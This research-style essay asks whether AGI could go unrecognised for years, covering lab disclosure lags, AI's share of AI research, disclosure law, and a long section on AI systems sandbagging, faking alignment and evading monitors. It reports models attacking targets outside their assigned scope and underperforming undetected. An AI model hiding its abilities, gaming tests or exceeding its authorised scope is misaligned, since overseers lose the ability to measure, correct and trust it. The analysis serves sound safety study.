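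In the scenario *AI 2027*, a company called OpenBrain has Agent-3 by March 2027. In July it announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a smaller, cheaper version, Agent-3-mini. It has Agent-4 by September, and a whistleblower tells the press about it in October. The public therefore learns of Agent-3 four months late and of Agent-4 about one month late. Neither model stays secret for a year, even though the story is built around secret models and one company is far ahead. *AI 2027* supports the idea that the public could be looking at the wrong model during the months that matter most, but not the idea of a delay of many years.

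The gap between companies may also be smaller than in the AI 2027 scenario. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post on LessWrong, objects to the scenario's single front-runner because the leading laboratories are "largely within spitting distance of each other". Researchers take what they know with them when they change employers, and non-disclosure agreements only partly prevent this. The counterargument in the scenario is that access to the best internal models will give a compounding advantage and widen the gaps.

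### How long recent models stayed inside

According to Tech Trenches, Dario Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. During that period, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, about two months after releasing Opus 4.6 in February. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post, estimates that the new model represented more than eight months of progress at the earlier pace. The post also mentions leaked information about where the model fit in Anthropic's lineup.

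OpenAI's dates are harder to establish. Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reported the company's warning about GPT-6 Astra on 7 August 2026. OpenAI paused some of its internal work with the model the same day, so it was already using the model by then. The public learned of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, from the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved a planned October release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

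The Anthropic models in the table appear under the names that the company gave METR, which The Indian Express lists in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

| Model | First known inside | First public disclosure | Release | Inside to disclosure | Inside to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 | About 2 months | About 4 months |
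| Anthropic's "Model 2" | July 2026 (training ends) | 5 November 2026 | None by 5 November | 3 to 4 months | Over 3 months |
| Anthropic's "Model 4" | September–October 2026 (training ends) | 5 November 2026 | None by 5 November | Up to 2 months | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Unknown | At least 27 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | Shelved | Unknown | Unknown |
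| OpenAI's mathematics model | By September 2026 | September 2026 | None by 6 October | Unknown | Unknown |

Where both dates are known, the public learned of the model within about four months. The sample is small, and it is biased towards short gaps because it excludes undisclosed models. For the OpenAI models, the first column gives only the latest possible date, so the true intervals are longer. The version of Mythos that Anthropic released in June may differ from the one it had in February.

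Outsiders have tested some of these models more than others. METR tested an early version of Mythos in March. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. TNW reported that, in a simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs. Nobody outside OpenAI has published tests of GPT-6.1, so the only evidence of its ability is what the company and a newspaper's sources have said.

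The mathematics model is unusual because OpenAI has shown what it can do without letting anyone use it. In September the company claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), it published 722 manuscripts from the same model. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Anyone can rerun that check, though a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Outsiders can therefore verify part of the model's output, but they cannot find out how often it failed, how much it cost to run or how much help it had, all of which would matter for deciding whether it could do a mathematician's job.

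### Figures on AI's share of AI research

An internal system able to automate work would probably start with the developer's own. Both companies publish figures on this.

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026, over 90% in September | Anthropic |
| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
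| "Automated research intern" | Reached by 6 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Staff members' own productivity | About 12 times in October 2026 | Anthropic staff, in informal polls |
| Pace of improvement since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier pace | METR, from Anthropic's data |

Merged code is code that the company has accepted into its software. Anthropic gave the May figure in *When AI builds itself* and the September one in its prospectus, the document it filed for investors before selling shares. According to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), the average Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's models did not improve nearly 45 times as fast. Much of research is not coding, and when code takes less effort to write, people write more of it, including code for experiments they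 would once have skipped.

The 26 per cent figure comes from Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic rated its work from Slack messages and other internal records, as Mint explains in *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and found no area at AL5. Using Claude as a rater is a weakness, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

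In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own measurements, the company had one. However, Help Net Security reported that humans still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Such an intern is useful, but it could not replace the research staff.

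Only METR's figure comes from an outside organisation, and Anthropic supplied the data. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks with the company's internal records and interviewed about fifteen staff. It estimated that the models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

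Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The index could also exaggerate the improvement in ordinary work, because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

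Unreleased models account for part of METR's estimated speed-up of 1.9 times. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said its own estimate was higher because it included newer models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public scores could reasonably see one jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. Secrecy did hide some of the speed-up, but the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure, and outsiders who trusted Anthropic's published estimate were not far wrong.

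### The threshold Anthropic crossed on paper

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but admitted that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

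In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration and found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it might cross "imminently", and on 10 November that it had. Nicholas Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes the second filing's qualification that Anthropic based the decision on its rate of progress and the models it expected, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before that filing, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and stated that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

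If METR's suspicion about the July models is right, Anthropic took 118 days to accept that it had crossed a threshold it had written itself and for which it held all the data. This is the closest thing to a measured recognition lag inside a laboratory, but there may have been no lag. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times, just short of the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, nevertheless read its report and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company had crossed it. The estimate is uncertain enough that people could disagree for months about the date of the crossing without anyone hiding anything.

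Anthropic warned investors that the data it uses to judge the pace of progress arrive late, so it may not identify a large acceleration until after it has happened. It also has some reason to be slow to recognise one, because under its rules it plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring in place by the time it crosses that threshold. Its reports can also fall behind its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February 2026 report covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and so did not apply to Mythos Preview, which Amodei later said Anthropic had that same month.

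Doubling the pace falls far short of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet do this but might be able to "in the near future". CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported that METR had found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. The internal models of late 2026 were ahead of the public ones, but METR's evidence does not suggest that Anthropic was hiding a system able to do most human work.

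### What the law requires before release

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers some internal use of AI models. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from using its own models internally. It must also send summaries of its assessments of these internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The public has no right to see the summaries. A developer must report on a particular model only when it deploys that model to others. The law also protects employees who work on safety if they report a catastrophic danger.

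New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, largely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days in most cases. In the European Union, most duties under the AI Act begin when a company places a model on the market, and the Act exempts research and testing before that. A company planning to market a model must still notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training will use more than 10^25 operations. The notice would reveal that a large model is coming, but not what it can do.

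None of these laws requires a developer to announce that an unreleased model can do most human work. California's summaries cover catastrophic risk, so a system that could replace accountants might never appear in them. Officials might learn of a dangerous ability within months, while everyone else waited for a release. Anthropic's disclosures to investors gave the public more information, because a misleading prospectus carries legal risk. That risk applies mainly to companies that sell shares to the public, and even they can describe a risk without describing the model behind it.

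### Whether a secret could last for years

Money is a strong reason to expect release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. A company in that position needs customers, who will pay most for its best model. Waiting even a few months can also set a developer back. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of its lead by holding Mythos back. If a rival reaches the same ability and sells it, the ability is no longer secret, though the first developer could still conceal how early it got there.

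Many people would also have to keep quiet. If a secret has a 5 per cent chance of coming out each month, through a leak, a departing employee, a rival or a release, it has a 54 per cent chance of lasting one year and about a 5 per cent chance of lasting five. The intervals in the table suggest a much higher monthly chance for recent models. But companies would guard a system able to automate most work more carefully than an ordinary new model, and a government might help them.

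Partial disclosure can leave outsiders without the details they need to check a laboratory's claims. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR conceded that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should. Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, because the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one. In both cases, outsiders still learned that internal models existed, that progress was faster and roughly by how much.

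The argument that a company could keep a superintelligence secret for years depends on its lead growing. A lead here is the number of months a rival would need, at its own pace, to reach the leader's current level. If the leader moves k times as fast as the rival and starts L months ahead, then after t months its lead is L + (k − 1)t. With a three-month start and twice the rival's speed, a company needs 57 months to build a five-year lead. At three times the speed it needs 28.5 months, and at ten times a little over six. The figures for two and three assume that rivals never speed up, though they have similar tools and could hire the leader's staff.

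Keeping the secret for years would depend on tenfold acceleration, and nobody has measured anything close to that. Even then, the five-year lead would apply only to the leader's newest system. Rivals would match its first system able to automate work much sooner if the leader was only a few months ahead when it built that system. A company could then keep a superintelligence to itself for years after everyone had accepted that AGI existed, provided it didn't use the superintelligence for anything outsiders would notice.

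## Systems that hide what they can do

In another version of the scenario, the system also hides what it can do from its developer by sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. Leaks and departing employees could not expose the secret, because nobody on the staff would know it.

### Playing nice and playing dumb

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of such a system in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In an excerpt, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, researchers raise an AI's intelligence step by step in a closed test environment. The smarter it gets, the better it behaves, so they let it out. The AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once nobody can stop it, a change Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

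The researchers in this story know how intelligent their AI is but are wrong about its goals. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher calls the AI's strategy "play nice" and distinguishes it from "play dumb", in which the AI also conceals its intelligence. Only playing dumb delays recognition of the AI's abilities. Bostrom allows for it in a passage Danaher quotes, where an AI underreports its progress and "deliberately flunk[s] some of the harder tests" to avoid causing alarm.

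With either strategy, the AI hides only until it is strong enough to win. An AI that improved quickly might need to hide for only a few weeks. For the lag to last years, the AI would have to become clever enough to fool its makers and then remain too weak to act for years.

### Unrecognised prepotence

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe a similar mistake from the developers' side. They call an AI system prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try.

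A prepotent system need not be a superintelligence. A virus can kill an animal without being more intelligent, because it only has to get past the immune system. Similarly, an AI that copied itself too fast for anyone to intervene could be prepotent but very bad at accountancy. Critch and Krueger also consider an AI that persuades nations to give up control of their resources, and one that outdoes the world's best scientists and engineers at research. Only the last of these could clearly automate a great deal of work.

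Prepotence is unrecognised if the developers fail to notice it before the system is both prepotent and deployed. A system may become prepotent after its release without hiding anything, while its developers are not watching or cannot work out what is happening. In other cases the system's behaviour obscures what it can do, which Critch and Krueger call capability obfuscation. They give two ways this could happen.

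An AI system can come to hide its abilities through selection or planning. Developers who discard every system that looks dangerous will keep the harmless ones and any dangerous ones that look harmless, even if no system intends to deceive them. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) gives the example of digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" while a researcher tested how fast they replicated, and sped up again after the test. With planning, a system that can reason about people learns that looking weak gets it deployed, so it hides what it can do.

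Either way, the developers underestimate the system, choose safeguards for a weaker one and release it. Critch and Krueger add that a team so wrong about a system's power has probably based its safety work on false assumptions, and may well be wrong about the system's goals too. This is a reason to fear concealment but not to expect it to last, because the mistake does its harm at deployment and would be just as bad if it lasted only a week.

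### What years of concealment would take

Anyone who predicts years of concealment has to believe that the system has a reason to hide its ability, that it can tell when people are measuring that ability, that its copies and successors will hide it consistently whatever people use them for, that further training won't bring it out, and that no rival system will show the world what is possible.

An AI system might hide its abilities to avoid being shut down or altered. *Treacherous Turn*, an article on the Alignment Forum, suggests that a system may want to appear friendly while its operators can still shut it down or change its goals. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions earlier experiments in which leading models underperformed when prompts led them to believe that high ability would result in shutdown or the removal of their knowledge.

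David Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, objects that this kind of deception requires a very long-term goal, because the model has to care more about what it will achieve after escaping oversight than about everything it could achieve before. Scheming for the distant future also reduces the model's reward now, so training should push against it. One reply is that selection can produce hiding without any goal, and that a model with only short-term goals may still deliberately fail a test if passing would threaten it. That reply explains a bad score on one test much better than five years of bad scores.

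The next premise is that a model can tell when it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental OpenAI training run. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show. However, a model that recognised only one test in five would reveal what it can do in the other four. The true rate may be higher, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it, but to stay hidden for years it would have to recognise almost every test.

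Developers can also build tests from real work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation, built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, that the company used to look for misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra. A system unable to tell such tests from real jobs could hide its abilities all the time, but then it would seem useless and few people would give it work.

Keeping a deception consistent is harder still. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a reply to Bostrom's book, argues that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because a web of lies quickly becomes complicated. The same problem arises with hiding ability. An AI learning to deceive will presumably be bad at it at first, and its makers may catch it then. The reply is that copies of one model share the same internal settings, so they can all arrive at the same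 policy without communicating. Concealment that arises through selection also has no clumsy early stage in which makers could catch it.

Even a very careful system would make mistakes. Suppose that a model does a billion tasks a year and accidentally shows its full ability in one out of a million, which makes a thousand slips a year. Users may dismiss a slip as luck, or assume that the model had seen the answer in training. If they recognise only one slip in a thousand, they will make one discovery a year on average, and the chance of none in five years is e^(−5), or about 0.7 per cent. This assumes that the slips are independent. Discovery is less likely if they all occur in one obscure kind of task.

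### Bringing the ability out

Testers have trouble recognising sandbagging from a model's answers. The basic reason, according to *Propensities Please* (2026), is that they may not know the model's true ability. Psychologists can catch some people who feign memory loss by giving them a test with two possible answers to each question. Somebody who really can't remember will get about half of them right, so anyone who scores far below half must know the answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models told to do badly, but the method would not have caught them because they did not systematically avoid the right answers.

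Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal whether it is hiding what it can do, either. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on tests without its monitors detecting it, though mostly in adversarial tests that instructed the model to evade the monitors. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that progress in intelligence does not guarantee equal progress in control, according to the Israeli news site Ynet.

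Further training works much better. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team tried to find those two. After 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly. It had missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train, it classified two correctly, which was still worse than chance.

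The team was bad at detecting sandbagging but found a way to remove it. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes raised the scores of other models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This hardly matters for recognising an ability, because in either case the developer can now see the model do the work.

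This result calls for some caution. Taylor and colleagues built both sandbaggers from one base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and warn that sandbagging could be harder to train out of a model that hides its abilities for its own reasons. Demonstrations of other tasks did not remove the sandbagging, so a developer would need demonstrations of each kind of work. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) also reports that some models built for the purpose resisted training meant to bring out their abilities.

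A demonstration also requires somebody who can do the task. Employers have enormous archives of finished accounts, contracts and code that can serve as demonstrations of ordinary work, but there are no examples of work beyond any human's ability. An AI would therefore find it much harder to hide that it could do an accountant's job than to hide an ability no human has. People might accept it as AGI without realising that it was a superintelligence.

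The remaining problem for a system that hides is that a rival could expose it. Danaher reads Bostrom's case for doom as starting from the premise that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over every other intelligence simply by being first. A system with that advantage could avoid being exposed by a rival, but it would also have little reason to keep hiding. Concealment can therefore last only while the system is too weak to gain that advantage and nobody else builds an equally able system that works openly. The leading laboratories seem to be months apart, so these conditions are unlikely to hold for years. Once a rival's model does the work, the first developer will ask why its own model, trained with similar resources, cannot.

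Similar training methods might give every laboratory's models the same inclination to hide what they can do. Even then, the ability would go unrecognised only if all of them kept hiding it, including open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can retrain.

### Doing the work while hiding the ability

Hiding abilities fits badly with the main scenario, in which an AI takes on harder and harder work for years, because each job it finishes shows that it can do that job. To seem less capable, the AI would have to do badly at the work that is supposed to make it indispensable. An AI that hid only its intentions would still do the work well.

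The two can be combined if the AI reveals its ability a little at a time, which would look like ordinary progress from outside. But it would have to hold back a great deal. If time horizons double every four months, an AI whose visible ability lags its real ability by five years could do tasks that take a person 16 working years while appearing to struggle with one-hour tasks. Meanwhile, its developer would be spending heavily to get slightly more out of it.

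Some kinds of work are easier to do badly on purpose than others. In the experiments of *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models*, models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to underperform on programming tasks and then produced correct code anyway. The paper suggests that having to write a program that runs makes it harder to act on that intention. This may only mean that those models were not very good at sabotage. Still, it is easier to tell that a program doesn't work than that a business plan is mediocre on purpose. Taylor and colleagues tested only tasks with clear right answers and think that sandbagging may be harder to detect on open-ended ones. An AI might therefore do the routine parts of many jobs openly and hide how good its judgement is. People would then take longer to recognise its highest abilities, but they would already have noticed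 that it was doing most of the other work.

Stored models offer another check. A model saved in 2028 cannot adapt to methods invented in 2031. If researchers retrain it with those methods and it does the work, they will have found the hidden ability and shown that it existed by 2028.

### Whether anyone could know

Danaher argues that if an AI could play dumb, one may already be doing so. His examples are IBM's Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Google's self-driving car. He sees two ways to respond. One is to dismiss the conclusion as absurd and reject the premise, since engineers routinely and successfully judge machines by their past behaviour. The other is to take the conclusion seriously, in which case people should be far more worried than even Bostrom is and should probably stop AI research altogether.

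A failed test is some evidence that a model lacks an ability, but not proof. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a model lacks the ability, a 9 per cent chance that it has the ability and will show it, and a 1 per cent chance that it has the ability and will hide it. If the model fails the test, the chance that it is hiding the ability becomes 1/(1 + 90), or about 1.1 per cent. A thousand more tests of the same kind will not lower this figure, since a model that hides the ability will fail them all. But if further training exposes nine out of ten hiding models, and this one still fails after training, the chance drops to 0.1/(0.1 + 90), or about 0.11 per cent. The examiner is unable to reduce the suspicion only if no method has any chance of exposing a hiding model.

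*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses Rice's theorem to give a mathematical reason to think that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". The theorem applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No general procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

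For any program P, one can write a new program that silently runs P and then behaves as a superintelligence if, and only if, P finishes. A procedure that could tell whether any given program would ever display superintelligence could therefore also tell whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do that.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but people can still be right about a particular program. No procedure can decide for every program whether it plays good chess, yet everyone could see that IBM's Deep Blue did when it beat the world champion in 1997. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can prove things about restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think these methods are too limited for a superintelligence. They may be right that nobody will ever prove that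 a large model lacks some ability. But an employer who wants to know whether a model can finish a set of accounts within a week can run it for a week and check. The theorem depends on programs that might run for a billion years before doing anything clever, and nobody could use those to automate work.

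## Work done by AI and its trace in the economy

An AI that does paid work leaves evidence in the economy, whether or not anyone tests it. Its customers produce more or hire fewer people, their prices fall, and its developer earns money. A system able to do most knowledge work should therefore be hard to overlook once it is on sale. How noticeable it is depends on how quickly employers adopt it, and forecasts of adoption time range from under three years to several decades.

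### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published two weeks after *AI 2027*. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but to take decades to do so. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, sets out the four stages of this change. Invention yields new methods, such as better ways to train models. Innovation turns the methods into products. In adoption, people and companies start using the products, and in diffusion, they change their procedures, organisations, laws and habits to suit. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give language models as an example of invention, an AI code editor as an example of innovation, and people making simple apps for themselves as an example of adoption.

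Each stage can delay the next. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but the exam tests legal knowledge far more than the skills lawyers use with clients. A sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic did well in internal tests but then missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. After an experience like that, a hospital has good reason to test the next system for a long time before relying on it.

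Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they argue that better AI cannot remove most of the barriers to its economic impact, because those barriers lie outside the AI. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the disadvantages of the delay are obvious. In legal services, a firm that uses AI to work faster faces opponents who do the same, so much of the gain goes into competing with each other.

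They also separate deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. For most of that year, then, nearly everyone who judged AI by ChatGPT was judging it by a weaker model than one they could have selected.

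The obvious objection is that earlier technologies could not install themselves. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that a sufficiently flexible AI might adapt to a job, whereas employers had to redesign jobs around older machines. New companies might also adopt AI first and take business from more cautious ones. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would do away with laws and institutions, but they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

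### Electric motors in factories

The standard precedent is the electrification of American factories, which *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates from 1880 to 1930. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of factories' mechanical power in 1899. Electricity's share was just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

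In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners who bought electric motors kept the shafts and belts at first. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes the economic historian Paul David, who explains that replacing a factory that still worked was not profitable. In an intermediate arrangement called group drive, each motor turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines.

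Unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, spread in the 1920s, when companies were building many new plants. It removed the need for heavy shafts, so companies could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of production. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole factory. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929, after growing by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades.

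Giving every office worker an AI assistant while keeping the same meetings, approvals and job descriptions resembles group drive, an early form of factory electrification in which one electric motor drove a group of machines through shafts and belts. If the analogy holds, the large gains will come when companies design offices around AI, and an observer who looked only at productivity would date the technology's arrival decades too late.

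However, the gains from electric motors also depended on price changes that came after 1899. Electricity became much cheaper after 1914, as large power stations replaced small generators inside factories. Labour also became more expensive after mass immigration from Europe ended, with industrial wages 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to other prices than a decade earlier. David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to both changes together.

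Around 1900, some engineers foresaw what electricity would do to factories, shops and homes. Electrification therefore had a long diffusion gap but little recognition lag, at least among engineers. It shows that a technology's economic effects can arrive decades late, but it is not an example of experts overlooking a technology for that long.

### Alexander's ten years

Scott Alexander expects faster change, according to estimates that Astral Codex Ten published in June 2026. He gives AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He defines the diffusion gap as ending when AI does half of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25 per cent chance that the gap will last less than three years and a 50 per cent chance that it will last less than ten. He declines to give a 75 per cent figure because he thinks other changes would by then have made the idea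 of diffusion obsolete.

Alexander bases the figure of ten years on the personal computer, which he reckons took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He halves that time because AI has so far spread faster on nearly every measure.

He expects a shorter gap mainly because AI could carry out its own adoption. A company that wanted computers had to find technicians, security experts and specialised software. An AGI could do that work itself, starting the day after the customer signed the contract, and could even plan staff training. The main reason for a longer gap is regulation, which accounts for much of the probability he gives to a gap of more than three years and nearly all of what he gives to one of more than ten. But he notes that regulators have delayed even Waymo's self-driving taxis by only about five years. He expects AI to demonstrate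 its abilities first in jobs that need no official approval, and then to gain approval for others.

Narayanan and Kapoor would say that signing the contract is easier than the decisions that follow. The customer still has to decide who answers for mistakes, which departments to close and what to tell the union, and an AI that is good at installing software cannot make those decisions for the customer. Alexander's argument is strongest for new companies, because they have no existing departments to close.

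On his figures, superhuman AI will probably exist before ordinary offices have absorbed human-level AI. The chance of this is about 64 per cent if we fit a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) to each set of percentages and treat the two gaps as independent. In that case, someone waiting for automated offices as the sign of AGI would miss the arrival of superhuman AI.

### When productivity would rise

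AI's effects could appear in economic statistics before a ten-year diffusion gap ends. Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour of human work. If AI does a fraction f of all work, labour productivity is 1/(1 − f) times what it would otherwise be. This holds whether the people whose work it takes over find other jobs, which raises output, or stay unemployed, which reduces hours worked. The formula assumes that the AI does the work as well as people would and costs very little.

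*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) cites an estimate that jobs people can do from home account for 46 per cent of American wages. Those jobs can serve as a proxy for knowledge work. The table is based on the assumption that AI does 1 per cent of all work, measured by wages, on the capability date, and that its share follows an S-shaped curve. That share reaches half of knowledge work, or 23 per cent of all work, after ten years, which is Alexander's median.

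| Years after the capability date | Share of all work done by AI | Extra productivity growth a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – |
| 3 | 3% | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 6% | 1.6 points |
| 7 | 11% | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 23% | 4.9 points |

American productivity has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year over the long run, with good and bad spells lasting several years, so an extra 0.7 points could easily pass for a good spell. By the seventh year, AI would have more than doubled the usual rate, and the increase would be economists' main topic of debate. The statistics might therefore stay ambiguous for about five years, half the length of the gap. Even a visible rise might not settle the matter at once, because productivity growth, according to RAND, combines better-qualified labour, more capital per worker and a residual that covers everything else, none of which separately measures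 AI's contribution.

The starting figure of 1 per cent is in line with an early estimate that *Lab vs. Life* takes from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies that an hour of use saved about a quarter of an hour. Nobody could have used productivity statistics from that period to tell a brilliant AI from a mediocre one.

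### More code, fewer new products

Programming is the best place to look for early effects, because programmers adopted AI first and every change to their code leaves a record. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company whose management had set a public target of doubling output. Output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), reached 2.09 times its earlier level.

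The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Management's announcement of the target was associated with a change in output of only about 9 per cent, and each developer's gain began when that developer started using AI. Some of the increase came from longer hours, as developers were active about one more day a month and off-hours activity rose from 7 to 11 per cent, but this is far too little to explain a doubling.

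The developers needed about nine months with the tools to double their output. This is consistent with unused ability, meaning that the models could already do the work but the developers had to learn how to use them. But the models also improved over those months, so part of the delay may be due to the early models being too weak. A comparison with developers who started later, with better models, would help separate the two explanations, because they should have doubled their output sooner if weak models caused the delay and taken just as long if learning did.

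Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

A simple bottleneck could produce this difference. If coding takes up a share s of the work behind a release, and AI makes coding k times as fast, releases rise by a factor of 1/(1 − s + s/k). With k at 2.8, a 30 per cent rise in releases implies that coding is about 36 per cent of the work. At that share, releases would rise by only 56 per cent even if coding took no time. The calculation is rough, partly because the 180 per cent increase used to set k is the top of a range.

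These figures could mean either that the AI is unable to do the other 64 per cent, which includes deciding what to build and testing it with customers, or that companies have not yet asked it to. Downloads are limited by the hours people have for using apps, so a superb AI programmer could double the number of apps without increasing downloads.

### Surveys of companies

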